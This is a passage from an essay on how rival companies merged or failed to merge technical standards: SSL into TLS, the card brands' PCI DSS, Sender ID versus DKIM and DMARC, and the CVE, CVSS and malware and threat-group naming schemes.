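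The concession was large, but publicity undermined it. In an article that Hoffman (1996) quoted to the mailing list, InfoWorld reported that Microsoft had submitted a draft encryption standard to the IETF. Netscape had understood the document to be a starting point for private talks, and Elgamal (1996) complained that it had appeared "in all magazines" as Microsoft's proposed standard. He dismissed the recommended changes as irrelevant or possible security holes, and proposed that the group start from SSL 3.0 itself. Microsoft's Tom Stephens (1996) apologised for the confusion and said the company had never meant the document to be taken as a draft. InfoWorld had cited a Microsoft spokesman, so it is unclear who introduced the error.

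Netscape also had technical grounds for refusing. Karlton (1996) counted at least five independent versions of SSL 3.0 that already worked together, and said that nobody had analysed STLP as thoroughly as SSL 3.0. He warned that features that are safe alone may open a security hole when combined. Eric Murray (1996), an outside developer, also preferred SSL 3.0, because many people had reviewed it and Netscape had accepted good suggestions, including his. Fox didn't deny that Netscape had listened, but she objected that it had still decided what went in. She considered that reasonable for a company's own protocol but not for an internet standard.

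The name was also sensitive. A draft charter that Elgamal (1996) posted in March already called the working group Transport Layer Security (TLS). In May, when an IETF official was preparing to send a text to the organisation's leadership, Elgamal objected only that the name STLP already belonged to an "intermediate proposal".

### How SSL 3.0 became TLS 1.0

Dierks recalled a meeting at which Netscape and Microsoft agreed to let the IETF take over the protocol. As part of the deal, he wrote, the group had to change and rename SSL 3.0 so the IETF would not seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work.

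Documents from 1996 support most of this. Minutes by Stephens (1996) describe a meeting in Palo Alto on 29 May that fits Dierks's description. The 27 people present included Dierks, Fox, eight Netscape employees and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who moderated. But they made no recommendation about the name, and called TLS "the current handle". The worry about rubber-stamping appears a month later in Kemp (1996), *Re: IETF mtg discussion comments*, which contains notes on the working group's first official meeting, in Montreal. Kemp wrote that many of those present disliked the idea of simply approving one vendor's proposal. Dierks is probably right about why the new name stuck, but Netscape's own draft charter had used it before the bargaining began.

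The Montreal meeting adopted SSL 3.0 as its starting point, according to the official minutes by Treese (1996), *Transport Layer Security Working Group Meeting at the 36th IETF*. The group dropped much of what Microsoft had added. It decided to protect only reliable streams of data, which ruled out Microsoft's plan to cover datagrams, packets that may get lost. By Kemp's count, only two people favoured support for files encrypted in advance. Microsoft had more success with error messages. It had complained, in a passage quoted in *Re: Merged Transport Layer Protocol Development* (1996), that developers often could not tell why a server had refused their data. The Palo Alto meeting recommended better error reports, and TLS 1.0 defines 23 alerts.

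By October the group had missed its schedule. Allen (1996), in *Busted TLS Schedule, and a Proposal for Closure*, noted that Netscape and Microsoft both had SSL 3.0 in their browsers and servers, and suggested publishing it as TLS 1.0 with only clarifications added. Fox (1996) agreed that SSL 3.0 was now the de facto standard but asked why the group should not try to improve it, "rather than wasting everybody's time merely to rename it".

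Microsoft had therefore adopted Netscape's standard in its products before the IETF had published anything, as the payoff example predicts for a protocol, where a company loses a lot by going alone. The companies still disagreed over who would control later versions, and a neutral forum, unlike Netscape, could offer Microsoft a process that its competitor did not control.

The group settled the text in San Jose that December. Dierks presented a draft that specified the same "bits on the wire" as SSL 3.0, with ten modifications, most of them very minor, according to Thayer and Zamick (1996), *TLS WG Minutes*. The more important ones changed the authentication codes to the IETF's preferred formula, removed Fortezza, a proprietary encryption technology, and separated the protocol's two layers. Several people objected at first, but the group agreed unanimously after Jeff Schiller, the IETF's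 area director for security, pointed out that the IETF's leadership could disband a group that made no progress.

The finished standard, *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*, appeared in January 1999. Dierks and Allen (1999) called its differences from SSL 3.0 "not dramatic", but large enough that the two do not work together directly. A program that uses TLS 1.0 can fall back to SSL 3.0 when necessary.

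Every TLS 1.0 record contains the version number 3.1 because the protocol is a minor modification of SSL 3.0. Rodney Thayer had proposed calling it TLS 4.0. Allen (1996) replied that the changes amounted to 3.1 at most, but wanted to label the document 1.0 because this was the first version to go through the IETF's standards process. SSL 3.0 never went through that process, and the IETF published it only in 2011, as a historical record.

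### What the rivalry cost and what it improved

Dierks later thought the whole affair looked "silly", and some of the work was clearly wasted. He recalled that only Microsoft's own browser and server software ever supported PCT. Microsoft kept it in Windows until Windows Vista, according to the wiki entry *Private Communications Technology*, which calls it arguably a security risk because so few people used or tested it.

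The delay is harder to blame on the rivalry. The standard appeared almost two years after February 1997, when the group had planned to submit its text. But the 25 months between the San Jose meeting and publication were about average for an IETF standard in this period, by Simcoe's figures. Users lost little by waiting, since they already had SSL 3.0.

But Microsoft's challenge also drew attention to flaws in SSL 2.0 and probably improved SSL 3.0. It may have made Netscape more willing to give up control, too. Before PCT appeared, Netscape had proposed that the IETF form a group devoted to SSL. The group that the IETF eventually formed could consider several protocols and change whichever it chose.

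Giving up control also had a drawback. In her 2002 essay, Fox argued that Netscape lost its economic reason to develop SSL once the IETF took over, and that this froze the protocol in 1996. She worked for Netscape's old rival and wanted SSL extended, so she had some interest in calling it neglected. The IETF did publish improved versions later, and in 2021 it moved TLS 1.0 to "historic" status, according to its record for *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*. Still, Fox's argument suggests that companies may need the incentive of credit to maintain a standard as well as to draft it.

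### The card brands' separate rules

SSL protects a card number only on its way to the shop. After that, the number's safety depends on the shop's own computers, and the card brands had competing rules for securing them. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) lists Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program, Mastercard's Site Data Protection Program, American Express's Data Security Operating Policy, and Discover's Information Security and Compliance programme.

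A shop that accepted all four cards had four sets of rules for protecting the same computers. John Verdeschi of Mastercard said its programme and Visa's had the same goal but different documentation, definitions and standards, according to SC Media's *Visa and MasterCard act to align data protection*. Merchants bore much of the cost of the overlap.

In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard replaced their separate requirements with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The first version, Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), is dated 15 December and has twelve requirements, such as installing a firewall and encrypting card data sent over public networks. Each requirement includes detailed rules. For example, a merchant may not keep a card's three-digit security code after the payment goes through, and must install security updates within a month of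 their release.

The new name belonged to no single brand, but the copyright line still named Visa U.S.A. The rule on sending card data also recommended SSL and did not mention TLS, nearly six years after the IETF had published TLS 1.0. In both cases, a company's label stayed in use after the standard had been renamed.

Merchants now needed only one validation a year. Lorden (2005), in *Credit Report*, quoted a Visa executive promising that every major brand would accept the result, and reported that American Express, Discover, Diners Club and the Japanese brand JCB had endorsed the standard. Endorsement may not have meant full adoption, because the payment processor Global Payments described American Express as still reviewing the programme's goals. When all five brands founded a joint council in September 2006, Ogg (2006), in *Credit card companies form security council*, still called it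 the first time they had agreed on a single framework.

### What the brands unified and what they kept

The new body, the PCI Security Standards Council, took over the standard on 7 September 2006 and issued version 1.1 the same day. Ogg reported that the revision replaced vague words such as "periodically" with specific intervals such as "quarterly". The council also took charge of approving the companies that inspect merchants, so that all five brands would recognise the same inspectors.

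According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members*, the founders share ownership and governance of the council equally, which makes it neutral among the brands. It is less neutral between the brands and the merchants who have to follow the rules, because merchants can join, comment on drafts and elect a board of advisers but do not own the council.

Each brand remained responsible for enforcing the standard through its own compliance programme, according to the council's founding announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). Penalties had already differed between brands under the first version of the standard. Lorden reported that Visa's fines ran from $50,000 to $100,000 per incident, and up to $500,000 for serious violations such as storing the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe. Visa fined the merchant's bank, which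 could pass the fine on to the merchant if their contract allowed.

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, questioned this arrangement within two weeks. She said in ATM Marketplace's *PCI security council draws fire* (2006) that each brand would have to enforce the standard differently. The council's chairwoman replied that the brands' common goal would prevent any problem. Later rules suggest that Litan had a point. According to Global Payments, Mastercard decided that from January 2009 it would stop listing smaller service providers that had only assessed themselves. A month later Visa stopped listing all smaller providers, even those that had passed an inspection, unless they qualified for the higher class. Discover had its own reporting forms and deadline.

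The brands gave up their separate requirements but kept enforcement and the programmes that bore their names, which also let them keep some credit. An overview from the PCI Security Standards Council directs merchants to five separate compliance programmes, and the web addresses for Visa's and Mastercard's still contained the initials of their old ones.

### What pushed each side to merge

Card executives said they had merged their rules for their customers' sake. Verdeschi called data security "a noncompetitive issue", and a Discover executive told Ogg that the council would protect "our mutual customers" and make compliance easier. The companies were describing their own motives, but their actions were consistent with what they said. They unified the requirements and inspections, which merchants would otherwise have had to go through several times, but not the penalties, which mattered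 more to each brand's control.

The brands also had little public recognition to lose by sharing a standard. Few shoppers choose a card for the rules its issuer imposes on shops, but a careless shop can expose every brand's cards at once. The theft of 40 million card numbers from the processor CardSystems, discovered in June 2005, was a costly example of such shared exposure. It came too late to explain the 2004 standard, though it may have sped up the creation of the council.

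Netscape and Microsoft had more at stake, because each was trying to persuade developers to build on its technology. Dierks recalled that people in the industry did not want the protocol to split, so users' interests mattered here too. But they had no single set of rules to seek relief from, and a website could often avoid the split by supporting both protocols. SSL 3.0's early lead made a common protocol likely. The IETF made a common protocol easier for Microsoft to accept by offering a new name and a say in future versions, and Schiller's threat to disband the group helped end the argument.

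The card brands agreed on a text first and founded a neutral body 21 months later, whereas Netscape and Microsoft went to an existing body and then argued over the text. In both cases the leaders' work survived almost intact under a neutral name. The card merger also shows that companies can accept the same requirements and still respond differently when somebody falls short. Companies that accept the same ratings on the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale may differ in the same way.

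## Checking email senders, 2003–2015: one failed merger and one that held

In 2004 the IETF was considering two pairs of rival proposals for checking who had sent an email. The people behind each pair agreed to merge them. One merger, Sender ID, divided the working group that had to approve it, and few domains adopted it. The other, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), became a standard in 2007 and is now a routine part of email. The two mergers addressed the same problem in the same period and went through the same standards body, so they come close to a controlled comparison.

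### Two ways to catch a forged address

Email's original protocol lets a sender claim any address. Each message has two sender addresses. Mail servers give each other the return address when they transfer the message, and the reader sees the address in the From line. A fraudster can put a bank's address in both and ask for a password.

Suppose a bank emails a statement from statements@bank.example to Alice's address at her alumni association, which forwards her mail to her Yahoo account. Yahoo wants to know whether the message really came from the bank. DKIM co-author Callas (2023) recalled in *DKIM history, was IETF relevance (was Memories of Flag Day?)* that Yahoo's engineers described their problem in much the same way when they first asked for help with digital signatures.

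The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which independent developers created outside the IETF, checks the server that delivers the message. The bank publishes a list of its mail servers' network addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. Say the list has one entry, 192.0.2.10. When the bank's server connects to the alumni association's server, it gives statements@bank.example as the return address. The association's server looks up bank.example, finds 192.0.2.10 on the list and accepts the message. A fraudster's server at 198.51.100.7 would fail the same check.

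When the association forwards the statement, its own server connects to Yahoo, often with the bank's return address still attached. That server isn't on the bank's list, so a genuine message fails the check. Virus Bulletin (2009) considered the proposed workarounds worse than the problem.

A DKIM signature is part of the message, so it can be checked whichever route the message takes. The email engineer Murray Kucherawy described the steps in the slides *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)*. The bank creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one in the DNS. Its server puts the message into a standard form, so that small changes in spacing don't invalidate the signature, and uses the private key to compute the signature. It adds the signature in a new header, with directions for finding the public key. Yahoo fetches that key, puts the received message into the same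 form and checks the signature. If it matches, Yahoo knows that bank.example took some responsibility for the message, even though the association delivered it. If the association had added a footer, as mailing lists often do, the check would probably have failed.

Neither method shows that a message is legitimate. Spammers were among the first to adopt DKIM, which doesn't require the signing domain to match the one in the From line. A fraudster can also pass SPF by using a return address at a domain they own while the From line names a bank.

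### How Sender ID came apart

Microsoft's proposal, Caller ID for E-Mail, also relied on lists of authorised servers but checked a different address. It searched the message's headers for the "purported responsible address", the one most likely to belong to whoever had put the message into the mail stream. If Alice's alumni association had added a header naming itself as the resender, Yahoo would have checked the association's list of servers, and the statement would have passed.

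In 2004 Microsoft and Meng Weng Wong, an author of SPF, combined their designs as Sender ID. A new IETF working group, MARID, had until August to produce a standard. At a meeting on 4 August, according to the IETF's minutes (2004), the group agreed that Sender ID records should carry a new version label, because most people who had published SPF records expected receivers to check the return address. Harry Katz of Microsoft said that his company claimed patent rights over the core draft and would take comments on the licence to its lawyers. The chairs put off the licence question until the final comment period, which began on 23 August.

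Microsoft (2004) filed its patent disclosure the next day. It offered a free licence but did not identify the patent applications, which were still unpublished. On 2 September the group received *DEPLOY* (2004), an open letter in which the Apache Software Foundation refused to implement Sender ID. Apache's volunteers make SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, and other open-source software, which anyone may change and pass on.

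Apache objected mainly that the licence did not let recipients pass on their patent rights. Open-source software depends on this, since anyone who receives a copy may become a distributor. Under Microsoft's terms, a developer who wanted to rebrand and redistribute the code had to contact Microsoft, which would then learn of its competitors' plans. The licence also covered only software that complied with the specification, and Apache pointed out that internet software often does not. Apache also complained of a rush to adopt a design with little field experience and no consensus behind it. It said it would accept Sender ID if Microsoft gave the patents to a non-profit body that licensed them on open terms.

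Debian's *DEPLOY* (2004) followed two days later. Debian, a free operating system, promises users that they may freely change and redistribute everything in it, so it would have had to remove Sender ID from any program that included it. Debian said it had reached its decision independently, but it used Apache's letter as a starting point, so the two statements are not fully separate evidence. Apache and Debian both objected to any company holding such rights over core internet infrastructure.

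Opposition came from internet providers as well as open-source groups. According to a chronology by Cover Pages (2004), EarthLink said, on its lawyers' advice, that Microsoft had disclosed its terms too late and too incompletely. AOL, then the largest provider, withdrew its support on 15 September, though it said it would still publish Sender ID records for its own mail.

Microsoft replied that the licence was free and that few people would need to sign it. Katz said in eWeek's *Sender ID Wars Heat Up* (2004) that the company had only pending applications, so nobody needed to sign anything yet. Even later, people who used a licensed product or redistributed it under its own brand would not have to sign. In a list of questions and answers, which a participant quoted in *Microsoft claims the senderID license is free* (2004), Microsoft said the licence would also protect everyone who used the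 standard from one another's patent claims, because licensees had to offer their own Sender ID patents free in return.

Some open-source developers found this good enough. Sendmail, which made the leading mail server software, released a Sender ID module without signing, and its chief executive saw no reason ever to sign. Eric Raymond, president of the Open Source Initiative, said Microsoft's concession "looks like victory to me". But the organisation's lawyer, Lawrence Rosen, who was negotiating with Microsoft, told developers not to accept the terms.

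On 11 September MARID's chairs ruled that the group could not ignore the patent claims. Because nobody outside Microsoft could read the applications, the chairs also ruled out work on alternative methods that the claims might reasonably cover. The secrecy made it harder to design around the patents. The applications became public on 16 September, and the IETF closed the group six days later.

The IESG's *WG Action* (2004), the closing notice from the IETF's leadership, listed technical disagreements first. Participants had differed from the outset over what a domain should publish and how receivers should check it, and they kept reopening questions that earlier compromises should have settled. Patents and licences had made the choice harder by taking it "out of the realm of pure engineering". The notice proposed that supporters of each design publish it as an experiment and see what people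 used.

### What domains chose

The IETF published SPF and Sender ID as experiments in April 2006. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Wong and Schlitt, 2006) opens with a warning that receivers might apply Sender ID's checks to records written for SPF and then discard valid mail. The separate version label had not prevented this, because Sender ID could still read SPF's records.

Microsoft removed the licence obstacle later that year by promising, in *Interoperability By design*, not to sue anyone for patent infringement over software that used the specification. It also said that Sender ID already protected 5.5 million domains and about 36% of legitimate email.

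Independent counts came out very differently. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) collected three surveys of what domains had published in the DNS. Cisco queried the domains of the million most popular websites. The Trusted Domain Project, an open-source group, queried domains it had seen in email over 22 months, and Microsoft's Hotmail queried domains from its live mail.

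| Survey | Domains queried | SPF records | Sender ID records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1,000,000 | 395,659 (39.6%) | 5,291 (0.5%) |
| Trusted Domain Project | 278,353 | 149,985 (53.9%) | 7,285 (2.6%) |
| Hotmail | 100,000 | 46,221 text records, not divided by type | not available |

Microsoft had probably counted ordinary SPF records as Sender ID protection, which would explain most of the gap between its figures and these. SPF also had broader software support. A website promoting Sender ID listed 13 commercial products and no free open-source ones, while SPF's site listed 22 mail servers with built-in support, six code libraries and many add-ons.

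Kucherawy also reported that the two methods gave the same result for more than 95% of about 150,000 messages in the Trusted Domain Project's sample, and for about 80% of billions of messages at Hotmail. These figures don't show which method was right when the results differed, and no data showed that either was substantially more accurate. The document deliberately made no technical comparison. It concluded that SPF was in widespread use, that Sender ID had no strong community behind it, and that a shortage of software did not explain the outcome.

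SPF also had a smaller split, because its specification allowed domains to publish their lists in either of two types of DNS record. A domain that used only one type and a receiver that read only the other could both comply with the standard and still fail to work together. Hardly anyone adopted the newer type, so the problem remained mostly theoretical.

### How two signature schemes became DKIM

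Mark Delany of Yahoo developed DomainKeys in 2003. At Cisco, Jim Fenton and Michael Thomas designed Identified Internet Mail without knowing of Delany's work. Callas, whom both companies consulted within about two weeks of each other, called the parallel work convergent evolution.

Both schemes put a signature in a message header, but they handled keys differently. Under DomainKeys, the receiver fetched the public key from the DNS. Under Cisco's scheme, the receiver found the key in the message itself and checked with the sending domain, preferably through a key server, that the key was authorised. *Identified Internet Mail and DomainKeys* (Fenton, 2005) listed two more differences. Cisco's signatures included a copy of the signed headers and an expiry time, which DomainKeys signatures lacked. Cisco's key server could also give individual users their own keys.

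The IETF told the two camps to settle their differences before it would form a working group. The consultant Dave Crocker told Wagner (2005), in *Cisco, Yahoo Work on Authentication Differences*, that merging rival proposals inside the IETF usually went badly. According to Thomas (2023), in *IETF relevance (was Memories of Flag Day?)*, engineers from Yahoo, Cisco, Sendmail and the encryption company PGP worked out the merged draft at his house in San Francisco. Cisco's *E-Mail Authentication Proposal DomainKeys Identified Mail Submitted to the IETF* (2005) lists Microsoft among the thirteen companies that backed the draft when it went to the IETF in July 2005.

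Cisco gave up its key server, and DKIM stored keys in the DNS, as DomainKeys had. Thomas still regretted this in 2023, because Cisco's design protected key lookups with TLS, while the equivalent protection for the DNS never became widespread. Crocker thought the key server would have hindered adoption by requiring a new global database. Yahoo accepted Cisco's approach to signing headers. It gave up a substantial lead, since it was receiving more than 350 million DomainKeys messages a day, according to Cisco (2005), and senders now had to move to a new signature format. The new name combined the two old ones. The finished standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* by Allman, Callas and colleagues, lists two authors each from Yahoo and Cisco and one each from Sendmail and PGP.

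Yahoo and Cisco also held patents or had applied for them, but they asked much less of developers than Microsoft did.

| Term | Microsoft, Sender ID | Yahoo, DomainKeys and DKIM | Cisco, Identified Internet Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | None | None | None |
| Signed agreement | Required from developers once patents issued | None; a notice in the code was enough | None |
| Passing rights on | Not allowed | Allowed | Unnecessary, since the promise covered everyone |
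| Main condition | Offer one's own Sender ID patents free | Don't sue over patents on DomainKeys software | Don't sue Cisco over any patent |

Cisco (2004) limited its promise to a standard adopted by the IETF, which gave the company a reason to want agreement. Yahoo (2006) let developers choose between its own licence and version 2 of the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source licence. Daniel Quinlan, who had co-signed Apache's letter against Sender ID, thought Yahoo's and Cisco's terms came much closer to what open-source projects needed, though he asked other developers for a second opinion. Debian, which had refused Sender ID, distributed a DKIM library. In its notes on the package, Debian mentioned Yahoo's patent claims and said that ordinary users would probably have no legal trouble.

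Yahoo used its licence to claim credit. The licence required developers to include a prominent statement in their code that it incorporated Yahoo's intellectual property. It also reserved "DomainKeys" as a trademark. Developers could call their products "DomainKeys compliant" but could not use the trademark in a product's name.

### DMARC puts the methods together

Even with SPF and DKIM, a receiver didn't know what the domain's owner wanted it to do with a message that failed. Fourteen organisations developed a solution privately, as Yahoo and Cisco had done, and announced it in 2012 as DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance). Kucherawy lists among them large senders such as PayPal and Bank of America, and mailbox providers including Google, Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo.

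With DMARC, the bank uses a public DNS record to ask receivers to reject mail that fails and to send the bank daily reports. Yahoo then checks whether Alice's statement passes either SPF or DKIM for the domain in the From line. The forwarded statement fails SPF but has a valid DKIM signature from bank.example, so Yahoo delivers it. The fraudster who passed SPF with a different domain now fails, because that domain doesn't match the From line.

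SPF and DKIM could both survive because DMARC combined their results. DMARC appeared as RFC 7489 in 2015. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three since February 2024, according to DMARC Report, which sells monitoring for these standards.

### Was it credit, patents, technical fit or numbers?

The licence terms explain the different outcomes better than patents alone, since Microsoft, Yahoo and Cisco all claimed patent rights and offered free use. All three also limited their permission to what the specification required, which Apache had called incompatible with open source. Microsoft's demand for a signed agreement and its ban on passing rights on therefore probably did the most damage, though some developers may also have trusted Microsoft less. Sender ID did not recover after Microsoft dropped both requirements, but by then SPF had a two-year lead among the developers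 who had refused the licence.

Yahoo and Cisco also had an easier technical problem than MARID did. Yahoo's product manager, Miles Libbey, told Wagner that the general concepts were "effectively identical", and the two sides could settle most differences by choosing one method or the other. MARID's members disagreed about what to check. The later measurements suggest that this choice mattered less than they thought, at least for most messages, but nobody had those measurements in 2004.

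The number of parties is a weaker explanation for why DKIM held and Sender ID failed. A few engineers settled the main points of DKIM, but Callas remembered more than a dozen people at some of the meetings, and DMARC had fourteen founding organisations. Sender ID also began as a deal between a few people. The open-source developers whose software ran most mail servers had little part in that deal and could refuse to implement the result. Sendmail, by contrast, helped write DKIM. Forum shopping doesn't explain the difference, because both mergers went to the IETF.

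Some evidence suggests that Microsoft wanted to lead. Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6686*, accused it of obstructing SPF to promote its own design. Yakov Shafranovich, who had co-chaired an earlier research group on spam, said Microsoft had taken that group's ideas and added a patent. But Microsoft shared authorship of Sender ID with Wong, told MARID that the name was too generic to trademark, and later backed both DKIM and DMARC. Its reluctance to give up the patents may have had another cause. According to Matt Sergeant, an anti-spam engineer, a Microsoft manager said Bill Gates had vetoed donating them because the company was trying to build up its patents. This second-hand account suggests that Microsoft wanted control over patents more than recognition as the standard's author.

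Credit mattered to the people who worked on DKIM, and in 2023 Thomas and Crocker were still arguing over who had done the work. Crocker (2023), in *IETF relevance (was Memories of Flag Day?)*, described DKIM as mainly Yahoo's design, which Thomas called belittling. Yet the merger had held for 18 years. Yahoo and Cisco could share credit through DKIM's name and list of authors, and neither kept a licence that made other developers dependent on it.

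The comparison has an important flaw because DKIM's developers had seen Sender ID fail. Soon after MARID closed, Quinlan met people from Yahoo and Cisco at a government summit on email authentication and found them "genuinely interested" in making their licences work for open source. Microsoft's failure with Sender ID may have helped persuade them.

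## Naming and scoring threats, 1999–2025

A common name for a threat is easier to adopt than an email protocol, because a company can print it beside its own. But a company's own name also advertises its research. A newspaper that mentions the Russian hackers called Cozy Bear is repeating a name made up by CrowdStrike, a US security company. Names are therefore a hard test of whether competitors will give up some credit for the sake of compatibility. Security companies have agreed on numbers for software flaws and a way to score them, but common names for viruses and hacking groups have been much less successful.

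### One number for each flaw

The common list of flaws began because MITRE, a non-profit company that gives the US government technical support, had trouble combining the results of security tools from several vendors. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, gave the example of a flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One vendor's database called it "nfs-guess", and another's called it "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it together with other flaws under a third title. Somebody had to read all the descriptions to find out that they included the same flaw.

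Matching every pair of n databases takes n(n − 1)/2 tables, so a dozen databases need 66. Matching each database to one common list takes only 12. Mann and Christey acknowledged that translating through a common list loses some precision, but they thought the reduction in work justified it.

They proposed recording only a unique name and a short description of each flaw. Any further field, even the affected operating system, would have given people something else to disagree about. They also expected trouble over ownership, because information about flaws was "often tied to commercial interests" and one of the most complete databases was copyrighted. They thought a single neutral authority might eventually have to settle conflicts.

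MITRE took on that role itself and called the list Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In May 1999 it formed an editorial board with 12 vendors and research organisations. The list opened to the public in September with 321 entries, and competing vendors staffed its booth at a security conference, according to Martin, Christey and Baker in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*. MITRE deliberately limited CVE to linking other databases so that it would not compete with commercial products, and vendors could keep selling their own databases under their own names.

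Vendors that contributed also benefited. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE copies of their databases, about 8,400 records in all. After numbering a batch of flaws, MITRE sent each contributor a table linking the contributor's records to the CVE numbers, along with a list of newly numbered flaws the contributor had missed.

Adoption still depended on customers. In an exchange preserved in Doty's *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (1999), one vendor called CVE a good start but did not plan to rewrite its product's alerts "unless there's a huge demand for it". The US government helped create that demand. NIST recommended CVE to federal agencies in 2002, and in 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency began to require products that used CVE numbers for some purposes, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

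MITRE also let other organisations assign the numbers. Olson (2020) recalled in *Our CVE Story* that Microsoft took part from the early days, although the label "CVE Numbering Authority" dates only from February 2005. There were 24 such authorities in 2016, according to the CVE Program, and more than 400 in 40 countries by 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. A company can reserve a number before it discloses a flaw and print that number in the first announcement, so it loses no publicity by using the common name.

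### A common score, and what people do with it

A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate how serious it is. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, developed the CVSS scale to rate severity and published it in 2005. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, then took over its upkeep.

In version 3.1, a scorer makes eight judgements about a flaw, and a formula turns them into a number. One such flaw, in the online shop's search box, lets any visitor read other customers' orders.

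| Metric | Judgement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Works over the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged: the harm stays within the shop software | Selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | None | 0 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

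The first four values measure how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The last three measure the harm: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 3.595. CVSS rounds the sum, 7.482, up to 7.5, which is in the "high" range of 7.0 to 8.9.

Small disagreements can change that label. If a second scorer thinks the attacker needs a customer account, the value for privileges falls to 0.62, the score falls to 6.5, and the flaw becomes "medium". If a third scorer thinks the attacker could also alter any order, the loss of integrity is rated high, the score rises to 9.1, and the flaw becomes "critical".

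Such disagreements are common. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. They disagreed most about attack vector, user interaction and scope. Scope is also a problem in the shop example, because a scorer who regards the database as separate from the shop software would mark the scope as changed and get 8.6.

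Nine months later, 59 volunteers from the same group scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Wunder and colleagues found that inconsistency had more to do with problematic metrics than with a scorer's experience or knowledge of the instructions. About 85% of users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

Many vendors kept their own ratings. Microsoft and Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, label flaws as critical, important, moderate or low by their own criteria and also publish CVSS scores. Firefox and Chromium have their own levels too. A vendor may know better than an outside scorer how customers use its product, so a second rating can add information, but it also lets the vendor emphasise whichever rating it prefers. CVSS probably spread more easily because nobody had to give up an existing rating to use it, and AI developers later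 used it as a model for jailbreak scales. But its record suggests that a shared formula makes ratings comparable only if scorers apply it in the same way.

### Why common virus numbers failed

Antivirus companies had an older naming problem. A group of researchers proposed a naming convention in the early 1990s, but companies continued to use different names for the same malware. For example, *CME RIP* (Seltzer, 2008) pointed out that Sophos used the name W32/Bagle-AU for what its competitor Panda called Bagle.BE.

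In late 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security, Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro announced the Common Malware Enumeration (CME), according to Virus Bulletin's *Synchronized malware identification for the new year* (2004). MITRE ran it along the same lines as CVE. MITRE's *About CME* explains that companies could keep their own names for malware and add the common number.

A member company that found a serious new outbreak sent a sample to a central server. The server issued a number, such as CME-24, and passed the sample to the other members. It then stopped issuing numbers automatically for two hours, because several companies might be reporting the same outbreak. If members agreed during that time that a sample was a separate threat, they could force the server to issue another number.

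CME officially launched on 5 October 2005, and antivirus researchers at a conference in Dublin criticised it the same day. They noted that products identify malicious code differently, so one attack might get two numbers or two attacks might share one. eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reported that some critics also disliked the programme's dependence on the large vendors, and that only invited companies could join. A CME board member said he would suggest admitting more companies.

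By May 2008 the list had only 39 entries, the last from January 2007. MITRE's official explanation, in *CME Web Site Moved to Archive Status*, was that widespread outbreaks had given way to smaller, targeted attacks since late 2006, so the public had less need for common names.

Seltzer thought CME had been a mistake from the start. A software maker can get a number for a flaw before announcing it, but a virus spreads without warning. People most need a common name in the first few hours, when it is still unclear how large the outbreak is and which companies' reports describe the same virus. By the time a CME entry was useful, the crisis was likely to be over. Journalists also used livelier names than the CME numbers, calling CME-24 the KamaSutra worm.

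Competition for credit explains little of this failure. CME let every company keep its own names, and four of the largest vendors had backed it from the start. Smaller companies had some reason to resent a scheme they could not freely join, but an open scheme would still have faced the problems of speed and volume. The antivirus company Kaspersky was receiving tens of thousands of new samples a day by 2008.

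### Many names for the same hackers

Security companies also name the groups that carry out attacks. CrowdStrike calls one Russian group Cozy Bear, Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard, and other companies have called it APT29 or UNC2452. A customer who buys reports from two companies may not realise that the reports describe the same hackers.

For *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) collected 3,287 names for threat groups from public sources and linked any two that a published list gave as aliases, which produced 977 clusters. Of these, 62% contained only one name and 2% contained 15 or more. The groups with the most names tended to be those with the most public reports and the most vendors tracking them.

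The largest cluster had 520 names, which Roa and colleagues link to hackers associated with the Chinese military. One group is very unlikely to have 520 names. If one list matches A with B and another matches B with C, the method puts all three in one cluster, so a single false match can merge two unrelated groups. When Roa and colleagues checked the largest clusters by hand, they found false matches, as well as names that originally referred to a tool or a temporary label.

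Critics blame marketing for the number of names. Jen Easterly and Ciaran Martin, former heads of the US and British cybersecurity agencies, argued in Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* that a name such as Wicked Panda works as a brand and ties the hackers to the company that coined it. An unnamed industry analyst conceded that security companies had historically wanted their own naming schemes "for marketing purposes", according to OODA Loop's *The Private Sector Seeks to Minimize Cyber Threat Actor Attribution*. People in the industry rarely admit this, although the quotation is second-hand.

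The companies reply that their names refer to different things. CrowdStrike argues that vendors often see "different parts of the same puzzle" because each collects its own data from its own customers. Analysts start with individual break-ins, link those that share victims, malicious software or servers, and name a cluster once it is large enough. Two companies that have seen different break-ins may well have clusters that only partly overlap.

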